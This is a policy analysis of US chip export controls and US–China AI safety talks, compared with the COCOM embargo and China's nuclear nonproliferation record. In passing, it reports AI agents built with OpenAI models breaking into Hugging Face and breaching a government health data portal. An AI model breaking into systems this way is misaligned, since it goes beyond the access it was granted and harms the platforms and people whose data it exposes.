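If the exchange went ahead eleven days after the chip rule came out and dealt with model testing, that would be evidence against the idea that demands to lift controls dominate such talks. If Beijing let the date pass because of the rule, this would be the clearest case so far of chip controls stopping cooperation on AI safety. If a scheduling problem prevented the exchange, that would not be evidence either way.

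### Why the record cannot settle the dispute

China was under chip controls in both 2024 and 2026, and the United States was ahead in both years, so neither fact alone can explain why the talks went better in 2026.

AI itself had changed a great deal in between. Besides Mythos, there was the July incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These events gave both governments a reason to talk at the same time. Chinese researchers had also started to look for such dangers. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, whose tests for extreme risks gave results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his own company's. These developments might well have brought the two sides together even if the controls had been looser or tighter.

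The agreements are also the wrong kind to test the four-step argument. War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstandings. The agreements don't provide for verification or enforcement, and they don't limit what either country may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar purpose and remained rivals. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces that a European agreement of this type called for.

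The record shows that China will talk about AI safety under chip controls. But the four-step argument was about enforcement, and there is almost no evidence about that.

The incident channel may provide a modest test of the argument. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on which ones to pass on. Each would be telling its main rival about failures in its most advanced systems, a much bigger concession than a joint sentence about human control.

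Even a working channel would bind only the US and Chinese governments. To act as a co-guarantor, Beijing would have to uphold a rule agreed with Washington by taking steps such as ordering Huawei to turn away a foreign customer or pressing another government to accept inspectors. It has not reported doing either.

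## The COCOM embargo and US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear nonproliferation

The Cold War is a better guide than two years of AI talks to whether a state under export controls will help enforce rules on others. The United States and its allies embargoed exports of strategic goods to the Soviet Union through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which operated from 1950 to 1994. For much of that time, the Soviet Union also worked with the United States to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries.

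### How COCOM worked

Western governments set up COCOM in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, and it began work on 1 January 1950. The members signed no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that they had ever put their understanding in writing. They kept the committee's work secret, partly because an open debate might have forced some European governments to leave. When Australia joined in April 1989, the other members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to *Economic Containment*, a history of the committee by the political scientist Mastanduno.

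COCOM had three lists of controlled goods. The munitions list covered weapons and other military goods, and the atomic energy list covered nuclear reactors, their parts and sources of fissile material. Members seldom argued over these two lists, but they did over the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these to communist countries without COCOM's permission. They could sell others in limited quantities, or on condition that they reported how the buyer used them.

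A company that wanted an exception to the embargo applied to its own government, which put the case to the other members at a weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the request. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. American companies nevertheless made more than a third of the requests, largely because they led the world in computers. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

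COCOM could not punish violators. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a declassified note from the early 1980s, called COCOM's reliance on exporters to report their own sales perhaps its greatest limitation. The United States tried to compensate by requiring foreign companies to get an American licence before reselling American goods, much as BIS now claims authority over some chips made in foreign factories.

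### Computers and submarine propellers

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended this leniency. President Carter (1980) told Congress, in *Shipments of Agricultural Commodities to the Soviet Union*, that on 11 January 1980 the US Commerce Department had suspended all outstanding licences for exports to the Soviet Union and denied eight applications to sell high technology there. He also stopped the sale of 17 million tons of grain, so the sanctions went beyond military technology. Computer exports to the Soviet Union almost stopped that quarter, according to Kornis, Guthrie and colleagues (1980) in *22d Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee*.

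Washington then persuaded its partners to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions for goods under COCOM's general embargo, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The United States still followed this policy in February 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Against the Soviets May Be the Hottest Potato on Bush's Plate*.

Soviet agents responded partly by smuggling. In 1980 they began looking for milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, but no COCOM member could legally sell them such machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, to get around the rules. Toshiba Machine delivered the equipment between 1982 and 1984. Japanese investigators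 believed that the Soviet KGB had initiated the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

The sale became public in 1987, and the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, 1987). Several American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, and the Japanese government barred the company from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year. Japanese officials resented the American sanctions and argued that policing Japanese exports was their job, not Congress's (Los Angeles Times, *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*).

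Other firms besides Toshiba Machine broke the embargo. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Evasion was common, but the embargo still restricted Moscow enough that it used its intelligence service to buy machine tools. The White House said openly in a September 1987 text, published by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1987), that Western security rested on a "qualitative technology edge" in weapons and that COCOM existed to protect it.

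### Nuclear cooperation in the same years

*The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood in War on the Rocks, describes how American and Soviet negotiators drafted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Two of the negotiators, George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, agreed on the scope of international inspections while hiking near Lake Geneva.

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Washington wanted common rules for nuclear exports. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, worried that pushing for them would make the United States look like "everyone's maiden aunt". His staff suggested getting Soviet support first, and Moscow was willing. Kissinger's deputy observed that Soviet policy was no less restrictive than American policy in any area of nuclear exports.

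The resulting talks began in London in 1975 and led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The six governments that joined the Soviet Union at the first meetings all belonged to COCOM. They were withholding goods from the Soviet Union while agreeing with Soviet officials on what to withhold from other countries.

In August 1977 Moscow warned Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Western pressure stopped the preparations, but South Africa later built six bombs.

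The two governments also consulted regularly. Potter (2009) writes that ambassadors met every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s and that cooperation survived the invasion of Afghanistan. Declassified cables in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear* file on the Soviet Union suggest that it did, though less smoothly. In February 1981, thirteen months after Carter suspended the export licences, Soviet officials made detailed proposals for strengthening nonproliferation. They later complained that Washington was slow to answer. The invasion or the change of administration may have caused the delay.

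In December 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the US ambassador in Moscow to seek closer cooperation with the Soviets on nuclear nonproliferation. A month later COCOM held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, at Reagan's urging, to tighten the embargo.

Haig's successor, George Shultz, proposed two or three days of talks with Soviet officials in Washington for December 1982. His agenda included how to control sales to other countries of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. COCOM was denying the Soviet Union many such goods at the time.

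The two governments agreed in 1982 to consult regularly and held their fifth round of talks in Helsinki in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note*. The head of the American delegation said the aim was to align the two countries' positions before that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An earlier round took place in Vienna in February 1984, according to Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Toshiba Machine made its last shipments of milling machines that same year.

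The Soviet Union acted as a co-guarantor of nonproliferation, but it was less strict with its own partners. Haig complained that it was Libya's main nuclear supplier, had put little pressure on India and could press Cuba harder to join a treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America.

### Why the two could coexist

The Soviet record shows that an embargoed state can be a co-guarantor of a nonproliferation regime. The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear export rules and discussed how to tighten them while COCOM was restricting its purchases of Western computers.

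But the Soviet Union enforced the nuclear rules, which let it keep its arsenal, and used the KGB to get around the COCOM controls, which denied it technology. The Soviet case is consistent with the four-step argument's assumption that a state will not enforce controls that also deny it technology. It shows only that a state can be the target of one set of controls and still enforce another.

The closest thing to an exception was COCOM's atomic energy list, under which members withheld from the Soviet Union some of the same goods it was helping to keep from other countries. The Soviet Union could tolerate this because it made its own reactors and fissile material.

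The two governments cooperated mainly because both thought that more nuclear states would make them less safe. Haig told his ambassador to say so to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Scholars in both countries have since agreed that this shared interest persisted despite their governments' disputes (Potter and Bidgood 2018, *Once and Future Partners*; and, from Moscow, Orlov and Semenov 2021, *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*). Potter adds that the superpowers learned the value of cooperation from experience, after both had contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and then faced a nuclear-armed rival on its border.

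It also helped that the negotiations were separate. COCOM's members met in Paris without Soviet officials, so Moscow could not bargain over the embargo there. US and Soviet nonproliferation officials met in Vienna, Geneva and the two capitals, and some worked together for decades. The separation came more from the forums than from the bureaucracy in Washington, where the State Department led on both COCOM and the nuclear talks.

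Finally, the Soviet arsenal did not depend on embargoed goods. The Soviet Union had tested a nuclear bomb before COCOM existed. Western machine tools could make its submarines quieter, and the Norwegian police reported that some of the smuggled machinery had helped the Soviets make nuclear arms. But without these goods, the Soviet Union would still have been a nuclear power with the same place in the nonproliferation regime.

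If the embargo had seriously held back cooperation, cooperation should have improved after COCOM ended in March 1994. The evidence is mixed, and ending an embargo evidently doesn't produce cooperation by itself. *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021) includes an account of remarkable joint work between 1991 and 2014 to secure nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. But Potter thought in 2009 that cooperation had regressed in some important respects since the Cold War, and he blamed diverging views of nuclear threats and the declining influence of nonproliferation advocates in both capitals.

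### COCOM's easier rules for China

COCOM's treatment of China supports the same conclusion. During the Korean War its members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, and kept this "China differential" until 1957. In the 1980s they reversed it. A US trade agreement that gave Chinese goods normal tariffs took effect on 1 February 1980, three weeks after Carter suspended the Soviet licences. In 1985 COCOM approved faster handling of exceptions for China, and American requests for exceptions shifted from Soviet to Chinese customers.

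Yet in the 1980s the Soviet Union, which faced the stricter embargo, was a more careful nuclear exporter than China, which supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan. Looser controls were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear restraint. But this was not a fair test of whether offering looser controls in exchange for restraint would work, because Western governments eased the rules for China mostly to build up a counterweight to Moscow.

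In 1991 the National Academies proposed that COCOM sharply shorten its industrial list and normally approve sales of the remaining items if the buyer accepted conditions on use that COCOM could verify. MIRI's draft AI treaty takes a similar approach to chip sales between members.

### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

COCOM withheld many useful things from the Soviet Union, but nothing it needed to remain a nuclear power. The chip controls, by contrast, restrict an input to the technology that an AI regime would govern. The two cases would be more alike if the Soviet Union had had to import its enriched uranium from COCOM members. It would then have had a much stronger reason to demand an end to the embargo before cooperating on nonproliferation.

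China's current models bring it closer to the Soviet position, but how close depends on what the regime restricts. The two positions are quite close if the rules cover a fixed danger, such as models that can help someone make a biological weapon. Once a Chinese lab has such a model, Washington cannot take it away by withholding chips, and China has the same interest as other holders in keeping such models from terrorists.

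The comparison is weaker if the regime restricts the spread of whichever AI models are most advanced at the time. An old nuclear bomb still deters an enemy, but a leading AI model can become ordinary within a year or two, so China would need new chips to remain a leading AI power. The chip controls would therefore threaten the status that made China a plausible co-leader of the regime. This would change if Huawei could supply enough good chips, because China could then do without American ones, as the Soviet Union did without Western reactors.

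The Soviet Union was also more comfortable with suppliers' clubs than China is. Haig noted that the Soviet Union had rejected developing countries' demands for free transfers of nuclear technology. It had also proposed reviving the London suppliers' group, but the United States resisted because it feared developing countries would call the group discriminatory. China publicly opposes such groups, so it would have to give up more of its doctrine than the Soviet Union did.

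In 1985 Potter warned that Soviet restraint might weaken if economic motives began to outweigh nonproliferation, especially if the United States and other Western suppliers set a bad example. The Soviet state owned its nuclear exporters and could order them not to sell. The Chinese government has considerable power over its AI companies, but they compete for foreign users and can release a model worldwide within hours.

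Timing is also a problem, because American and Soviet negotiators founded the nuclear regime while the embargo was loosening. COCOM's industrial embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 161 in August 1965, three years before the treaty was signed. (The count is a rough measure, because one item could cover many products.) The value of approved exceptions then rose from $8 million in 1968 to $185 million in 1975, the year the London talks began. When Washington tightened the embargo in 1980, the treaty had been in force for ten years and officials on both sides had long worked together.

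The Soviet case therefore shows that well-established cooperation between rivals can survive a harsher embargo. It leaves open whether the United States and China could set up an AI nonproliferation regime while BIS is still adding restrictions.

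## How China went from nuclear and missile supplier to member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Soviet Union helped found the nuclear nonproliferation regime, but China at first denounced it and, in the early 1980s, apparently helped Pakistan build a bomb. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after the United States had repeatedly offered over two decades to lift sanctions or sell reactors in return for Chinese promises. This history is the closest precedent for a deal in which the United States eases technology restrictions and China helps stop proliferation.

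### From supplier to member

China's most serious reported act of proliferation dates from 1982. According to Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later headed Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, as well as uranium gas for enrichment and the blueprint of a weapon China had already tested. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a US Congressional Research Service report, relays his account. Khan had an interest in spreading the blame, but American intelligence reportedly concluded in 2004 that he had sold Libya a bomb design of Chinese origin, which supports part of his story.

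Chinese companies also sold nuclear goods without safeguards to countries in Latin America and Africa. In the late 1980s they began exporting ballistic and cruise missiles to the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002). *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt 2007) dates China's nuclear cooperation with Iran to June 1985. In 1991 China shipped Iran 1.8 tons of natural uranium, which international inspectors learned about only in 2003.

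China took on its commitments over the same years, so for a long time it was both joining the regime and undermining it.

| Date | What China did | Account in |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | Joined the International Atomic Energy Agency | Kan and Holt |
| November 1991 and February 1992 | Promised, tentatively, to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime | Kan |
| March 1992 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Kan |
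| October 1994 | Repeated the missile promise in a joint statement with Washington | Kan |
| May 1996 | Promised to make only safeguarded nuclear exports | Kan |
| September 1997 | Issued regulations on nuclear exports | Kan |
| October 1997 | Joined the Zangger Committee and promised to start no new nuclear projects in Iran | Kan and Holt |
| June 1998 | Issued regulations on dual-use nuclear exports | Kan |
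| November 2000 | Promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Kan |
| August 2002 | Published missile export rules and a control list | Kan |
| May 2004 | Joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Kan |

The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, keeps a list of goods that its members may export only if inspectors can check how the buyer uses them. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also required the buyer to open all its other declared nuclear facilities to inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, is a set of voluntary guidelines. It mainly targets missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but also covers components.

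The export regulations mattered because China had hardly any public rules before 1997. Its trade ministry relied on a general law from 1984, and officials said they also used internal decrees, which they never published. Medeiros writes that the same people often held senior posts at both the state nuclear company and the agency that regulated it, with a different business card for each job.

### Missile sanctions lifted for missile promises

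In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies for sending missile technology to Pakistan. Beijing then promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines, and Washington waived the sanctions in March 1992.

That November, China delivered 34 M-11 short-range missiles to Pakistan. The delivery came two months after President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan and could look like retaliation, though Kan thinks China had probably planned it earlier. In August 1993, Washington imposed wider sanctions covering China's whole aerospace ministry. It lifted them in November 1994, a month after China repeated its promise.

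The two sides made a similar trade in November 2000. The Clinton administration finally determined that China had sent Pakistan complete missiles, but it waived the sanctions. It also agreed to resume processing licences for satellite exports and to discuss extending an agreement on commercial launches by Chinese rockets. In return, China said it had no intention of helping any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and promised to publish export rules "as soon as possible".

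Within months a Chinese company had reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. The new Bush administration imposed sanctions in September 2001 and stopped satellite exports again. Part of the dispute was about contracts China had signed before the promise. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said in February 2002 that China should stop exempting them. China published its export rules that August, two months before a presidential summit in Texas. The rules lacked the missile regime's strong presumption against exporting complete missiles, and the United States left the sanctions in place.

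By 2002, according to Medeiros, China had narrowed its missile exports to dual-use help for a few countries, though this still substantially aided Pakistan's and Iran's programmes. He writes that Chinese officials repeatedly read their promises narrowly and that American officials oversold them. The US government also contradicted itself about what China had promised. A 1996 State Department fact sheet said China would follow both the missile regime's guidelines and its list of controlled goods, but a 2000 Senate report said the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines.

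### The ring magnets

In early 1996 news reports revealed that a subsidiary of China's state nuclear company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. Such magnets can be used in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The sale apparently broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined four years earlier, and some members of Congress called for sanctions. Secretary of State Warren Christopher reportedly told the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, to suspend new business in China for a month.

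On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Chinese leaders insisted that they had not known about the sale, and American officials said they had no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped Pakistan's weapons programme. China also made a new promise, which it stated the next day, to export nuclear goods only under safeguards, and it received nothing in return except avoiding sanctions.

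China did not fully keep the promise, at least at first. A CIA report on the second half of 1996 still named China as the principal supplier to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In 2003 the agency could not rule out continuing contacts. But Medeiros found that most of the cooperation had stopped by 2002.

The episode may have had its greatest effect inside the Chinese government. Publicity about the magnets made it look as if Beijing could not control its own nuclear company. Chinese officials told Medeiros that they came to see "assistance" as including visits by experts, exchanges of information and goods not on any control list. They spent the next year and a half writing regulations. A fairly vague promise, made under threat of sanctions, led to a public law that other governments could cite.

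### The nuclear agreement and the promise on Iran

American and Chinese officials began negotiating a civilian nuclear trade agreement in 1981. Washington wanted China to join the International Atomic Energy Agency and stop helping Pakistan. China joined the agency in January 1984. That month, Premier Zhao Ziyang said during a visit to the United States that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The two governments signed the agreement in July 1985.

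Beijing put little of this in writing. Edward Markey, a congressman who opposed the agreement, told a hearing that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy. Chinese officials would not sign the document, but they reportedly nodded. A State Department official later confirmed that China had promised only orally to require safeguards on its exports. China also refused international safeguards on the equipment it would buy, and accepted visits and exchanges of information instead.

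Congress approved the agreement in December 1985, and it formally took effect at the end of that month. But Congress barred exports under it until the president certified, among other things, that China's nonproliferation policy met American legal standards. Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made that certification, largely because China continued its contacts with Pakistan's programme. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and added conditions.

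Interest in the agreement revived in 1997, when Bill Clinton wanted a centrepiece for a state visit by the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin. American companies were lobbying for access to a market worth up to $50 billion. Shortly before the visit, China joined the Zangger Committee and promised Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, in a confidential letter, that it would begin no new nuclear projects in Iran. This promise went beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows civilian nuclear trade with Iran. Clinton signed the required certifications in January 1998. Congress's review ended in March, and the two governments could then implement the agreement, almost 13 years after Reagan had sent it to Congress.

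China then had to wait for the reactors. American officials wanted a blanket assurance that China would not pass US technology to other countries, while China offered assurances case by case. The Energy Department held up 16 applications to export technology, and the two governments did not reach an understanding until September 2003. Westinghouse signed a contract for four reactors in July 2007, nearly ten years after the promise on Iran.

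Beijing's record on that promise is less clear. American intelligence at first reported that the promise seemed to be holding, but dropped this remark in early 2001. Two years later the CIA's director, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from it. In 2007 a company in Dalian supplied Iran with graphite, special steels and other materials for its nuclear programme. Kan also cites reports of Chinese experts at an Iranian uranium mine and a centrifuge site. Most of these complaints concern companies and individuals, so Beijing may have given up large state projects but policed its exporters badly.

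### Why China changed

Medeiros has made the fullest study of these changes, based partly on interviews in Beijing. He argues that American rewards and penalties had a "significant and enduring" influence, and repeats the claim in his later book, summarised in Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*. He separates changes that would probably not have happened without Washington from those it only sped up. In his account, the success of American pressure depended on whether Beijing accepted the rule in question, whether it could control its exporters, and what else it wanted from its foreign policy.

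China's promise on Iran is good evidence of American influence, because the United States demanded it and no treaty required it. The missile promises are also good evidence, since almost no one else was pressing China to make them.

China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to do with specific American policies. Officials had debated joining since about 1987. The superpowers were cutting their arsenals, and more developing countries were joining, so the treaty looked less like a device for disarming the weak. Some Chinese writers thought it might help keep Japan or Taiwan from getting nuclear weapons. Others noticed that China had already largely accepted the duties of a treaty it was rejecting on principle.

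China decided to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it did largely because it wanted international standing. It was isolated after Tiananmen, and in June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. China announced that it would join that August, during a visit by Japanese prime minister Toshiki Kaifu. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since the crackdown, and Japan had provided about 70 percent of China's development aid before suspending much of it.

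A community of Chinese arms-control experts also formed in these years. Nuclear officials learned how other countries handled exports through contact with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and American scientists and academics met their Chinese counterparts at conferences. Zou Yunhua, an army colonel, was publicly defending the treaty a year before China joined. Without experts like her, Beijing would have had few people able to write export regulations, though their presence doesn't explain why it acted in 1991 or 1997.

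The results were best where these influences worked together. By the mid-1990s Beijing accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, and its nuclear industry wanted foreign technology and was small enough to control. None of this was true of missiles. Chinese officials did not accept that selling missiles was wrong in itself, the aerospace companies were large and wanted the money, and Beijing linked missile sales to American arms sales to Taiwan. American influence is therefore easiest to identify in the missile case, although it achieved the least there.

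Kan also reports a harsher view. China made many of its promises just before summits, and critics think it did so to improve relations with Washington rather than out of its own interest in nonproliferation. Medeiros partly agrees. He found that years of American pressure had taught Chinese officials to treat some of their promises as political favours that depended on how the United States behaved. China went back on some of these promises when Washington pursued missile defences that Beijing considered a threat.

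Because the United States pressed China throughout the period, nobody can know what China would have done without that pressure. Medeiros concedes that China may already have been moving towards export regulations when American diplomacy sped up the process. That seems a fair reading of the nuclear case generally.

### What China did as a member

China signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan on 5 May 2004, 23 days before the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to admit it. Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards, so the group's rules would normally have barred the sale, but they exempted contracts a member had signed before joining. The Bush administration supported China's admission anyway. One of its officials, John Wolf, told Congress that the administration had not seen the contract or received all the information it wanted on other projects China might exempt.

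China later agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma and claimed that these also followed from an earlier agreement. American officials disagreed and said China would need a special exemption. China went ahead without one, and by 2013 it had reportedly promised two further reactors in Karachi, with a loan of $6.5 billion. China said inspectors would have access to the Chashma reactors, which made the deal very different from handing over a bomb design. But China was stretching an exemption far beyond its purpose, and the United States was poorly placed to object because it had pressed the group to exempt India in 2008.

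American sanctions on Chinese companies continued as well. The Obama administration imposed them 18 times between 2009 and early 2015. The United States sanctioned one trader, Li Fangwei, or his companies 14 times in ten years over missile-related sales to Iran. Foreign reporters were able to contact him, but the Chinese authorities did not arrest him. It is hard to believe that a government with such tight control over its citizens could not have stopped him.

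Sanctions had some effect on large state companies. By 2006 several of them, including the arms maker NORINCO, were seeking American training in export controls. But in 2011 NORINCO and two other companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite a United Nations embargo.

Civilian nuclear trade continued despite all this. In April 2015, Barack Obama sent Congress a new 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with China to replace the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Holt, Nikitin and Kerr 2015). Proliferation sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals were still in force when the report came out that August.

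The Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit China when it applied in 2004, and China was still outside in January 2015. Opponents of its membership feared that China would obstruct decisions, gain access to shared intelligence and escape some American sanctions. China's conduct on missiles was already bad well before it applied, so the refusal to admit it was not the original cause. In 1998 the White House reportedly considered supporting Chinese membership in return for effective export controls, but China would say only that it was "actively studying" membership.

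China also began to enforce nonproliferation rules on others, as a co-guarantor would. An American official said in 2004 that China had helped block chemicals bound for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. China voted for UN sanctions on Iran four times between 2006 and 2010, and for several rounds against North Korea. In 2013 it published a list of about 900 items that Chinese companies could not sell to North Korea.

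China's enforcement had limits. It kept buying Iranian oil, protected North Korea from the harshest pressure and refused to join the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative, which intercepts suspect shipments. Like the Soviet Union, it was most lenient with its own partners. Still, China had been one of the regime's worst offenders in 1982, and by 2013 it was doing part of a co-guarantor's job.

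### How much carries over to AI

The United States never lifted all its technology restrictions to obtain these changes. It has banned arms sales to China since the Tiananmen crackdown, and it cut off satellite exports several times. COCOM's embargo lasted until 1994, although its members had eased the rules for China. Beijing still joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later enforced UN sanctions. This is good evidence that a state under technology controls may still be willing to enforce some rules on others.

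But China did not have to give up much, because it was already a recognised nuclear power and none of these export promises limited its own arsenal. The AI equivalent would be a promise to keep dangerous models and hacking tools away from terrorists and unstable governments. A treaty that capped the training of Chinese models would limit China's own capabilities, which Washington did not achieve, or even seek, in any of the three exchanges.

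Selling China reactors was also safer for the United States than selling it advanced AI chips would be. Kan and Holt explain that the Westinghouse reactors would not directly affect China's nuclear weapons programme, because reactors of this type are poorly suited to making weapons material and China already had others designed to make it. By contrast, the same advanced AI chip can be used for both harmless and dangerous work.

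The chip controls also work differently from the old missile sanctions. Washington imposed those sanctions because of particular exports to Pakistan, so Beijing could get them lifted by promising to stop. The chip controls are meant to limit China's own capabilities, and a Chinese promise about Pakistan or Iran would not do that. American officials could still trade some chips for such a promise, but they would be loosening those limits, a much bigger concession than lifting a sanction after the offending sales had stopped.

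Weak enforcement would do more damage in AI than it did with nuclear and missile exports. Chinese companies were often the first to break China's nuclear and missile promises, and Washington then had months or years to complain before the next shipment. With AI, a single lapse would be enough to spread a dangerous model if a Chinese lab published its weights.

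## Selling China finished AI chips while withholding chipmaking tools

In the 1990s the United States offered China nuclear reactors in return for promises about its exports. Since 2025 it has offered China older AI chips, mostly in return for a share of the revenue, while refusing to sell the machines used to make them.

Finished chips meet current demand but become uncompetitive within a few years. A lithography machine can print chips for decades, and the engineers who run it learn skills they can use in the next factory. Supporters of the policy hope that withholding good tools will keep Huawei's chips worse than Nvidia's, and that letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips will also deprive Huawei of the revenue it needs to improve.

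### The comparison with reactors and enrichment plants

Nuclear suppliers have long followed a similar policy, selling power reactors and fuel but very rarely enrichment plants, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium, and it now runs four South Korean reactors. Russia built Iran's reactor at Bushehr, supplies its fuel and takes back the spent fuel.

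Much like the Emirates with nuclear power, a buyer of finished chips can use the technology but needs a foreign supplier to keep doing so. The chip buyer is less dependent, though, because a chip keeps working without further deliveries until it breaks or becomes obsolete, while a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two.

A finished chip can also be used to train a harmful model, so in that respect it is more like enriched uranium than a nuclear reactor.

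### The controls on tools

The Dutch government has withheld ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from China since 2019, so Chinese factories rely on deep ultraviolet machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. The best of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. A factory can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of error.

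Later controls covered these older machines too. In October 2022 BIS restricted American tools and barred Americans from supporting China's advanced chip factories without a licence, so American toolmakers withdrew the engineers who serviced the machines. Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September and added two older models a year later. BIS issued a further rule on memory and tools in December 2024.

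The US government has shown little interest in relaxing these controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

### Where Chinese production stands

China makes advanced chips, but it doesn't make enough of them, and they aren't as good as the best. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak institute CEIAS, puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC's, and China's leading memory company, CXMT, three to four years behind its rivals. China has reportedly built a prototype EUV system, but CEIAS thinks it is most likely far from reliable.

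SMIC's newest process, called N+3, shows how far a factory can get without EUV. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), based on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, found that the process works for phones but expected it to fail for data-centre chips, partly because they are so much larger. The usual simple model of factory yield shows why size matters:

share of chips without a defect = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

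Suppose a process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of one square centimetre then comes out clean about 74 percent of the time, but an AI chip of eight square centimetres, about the size of an H100's die, does so only 9 percent of the time. Designers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts, though they lose performance. (The defect rate here is only an illustration, since SMIC does not publish its own.)

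Memory may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Chinese companies' share of the world memory market rose from 0.6 to 5 percent in four years, mostly because of CXMT. CXMT still mainly makes older kinds of memory.

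### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million of its cut-down H20 chips before the Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the ban, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. That summer the administration agreed to license H20 sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

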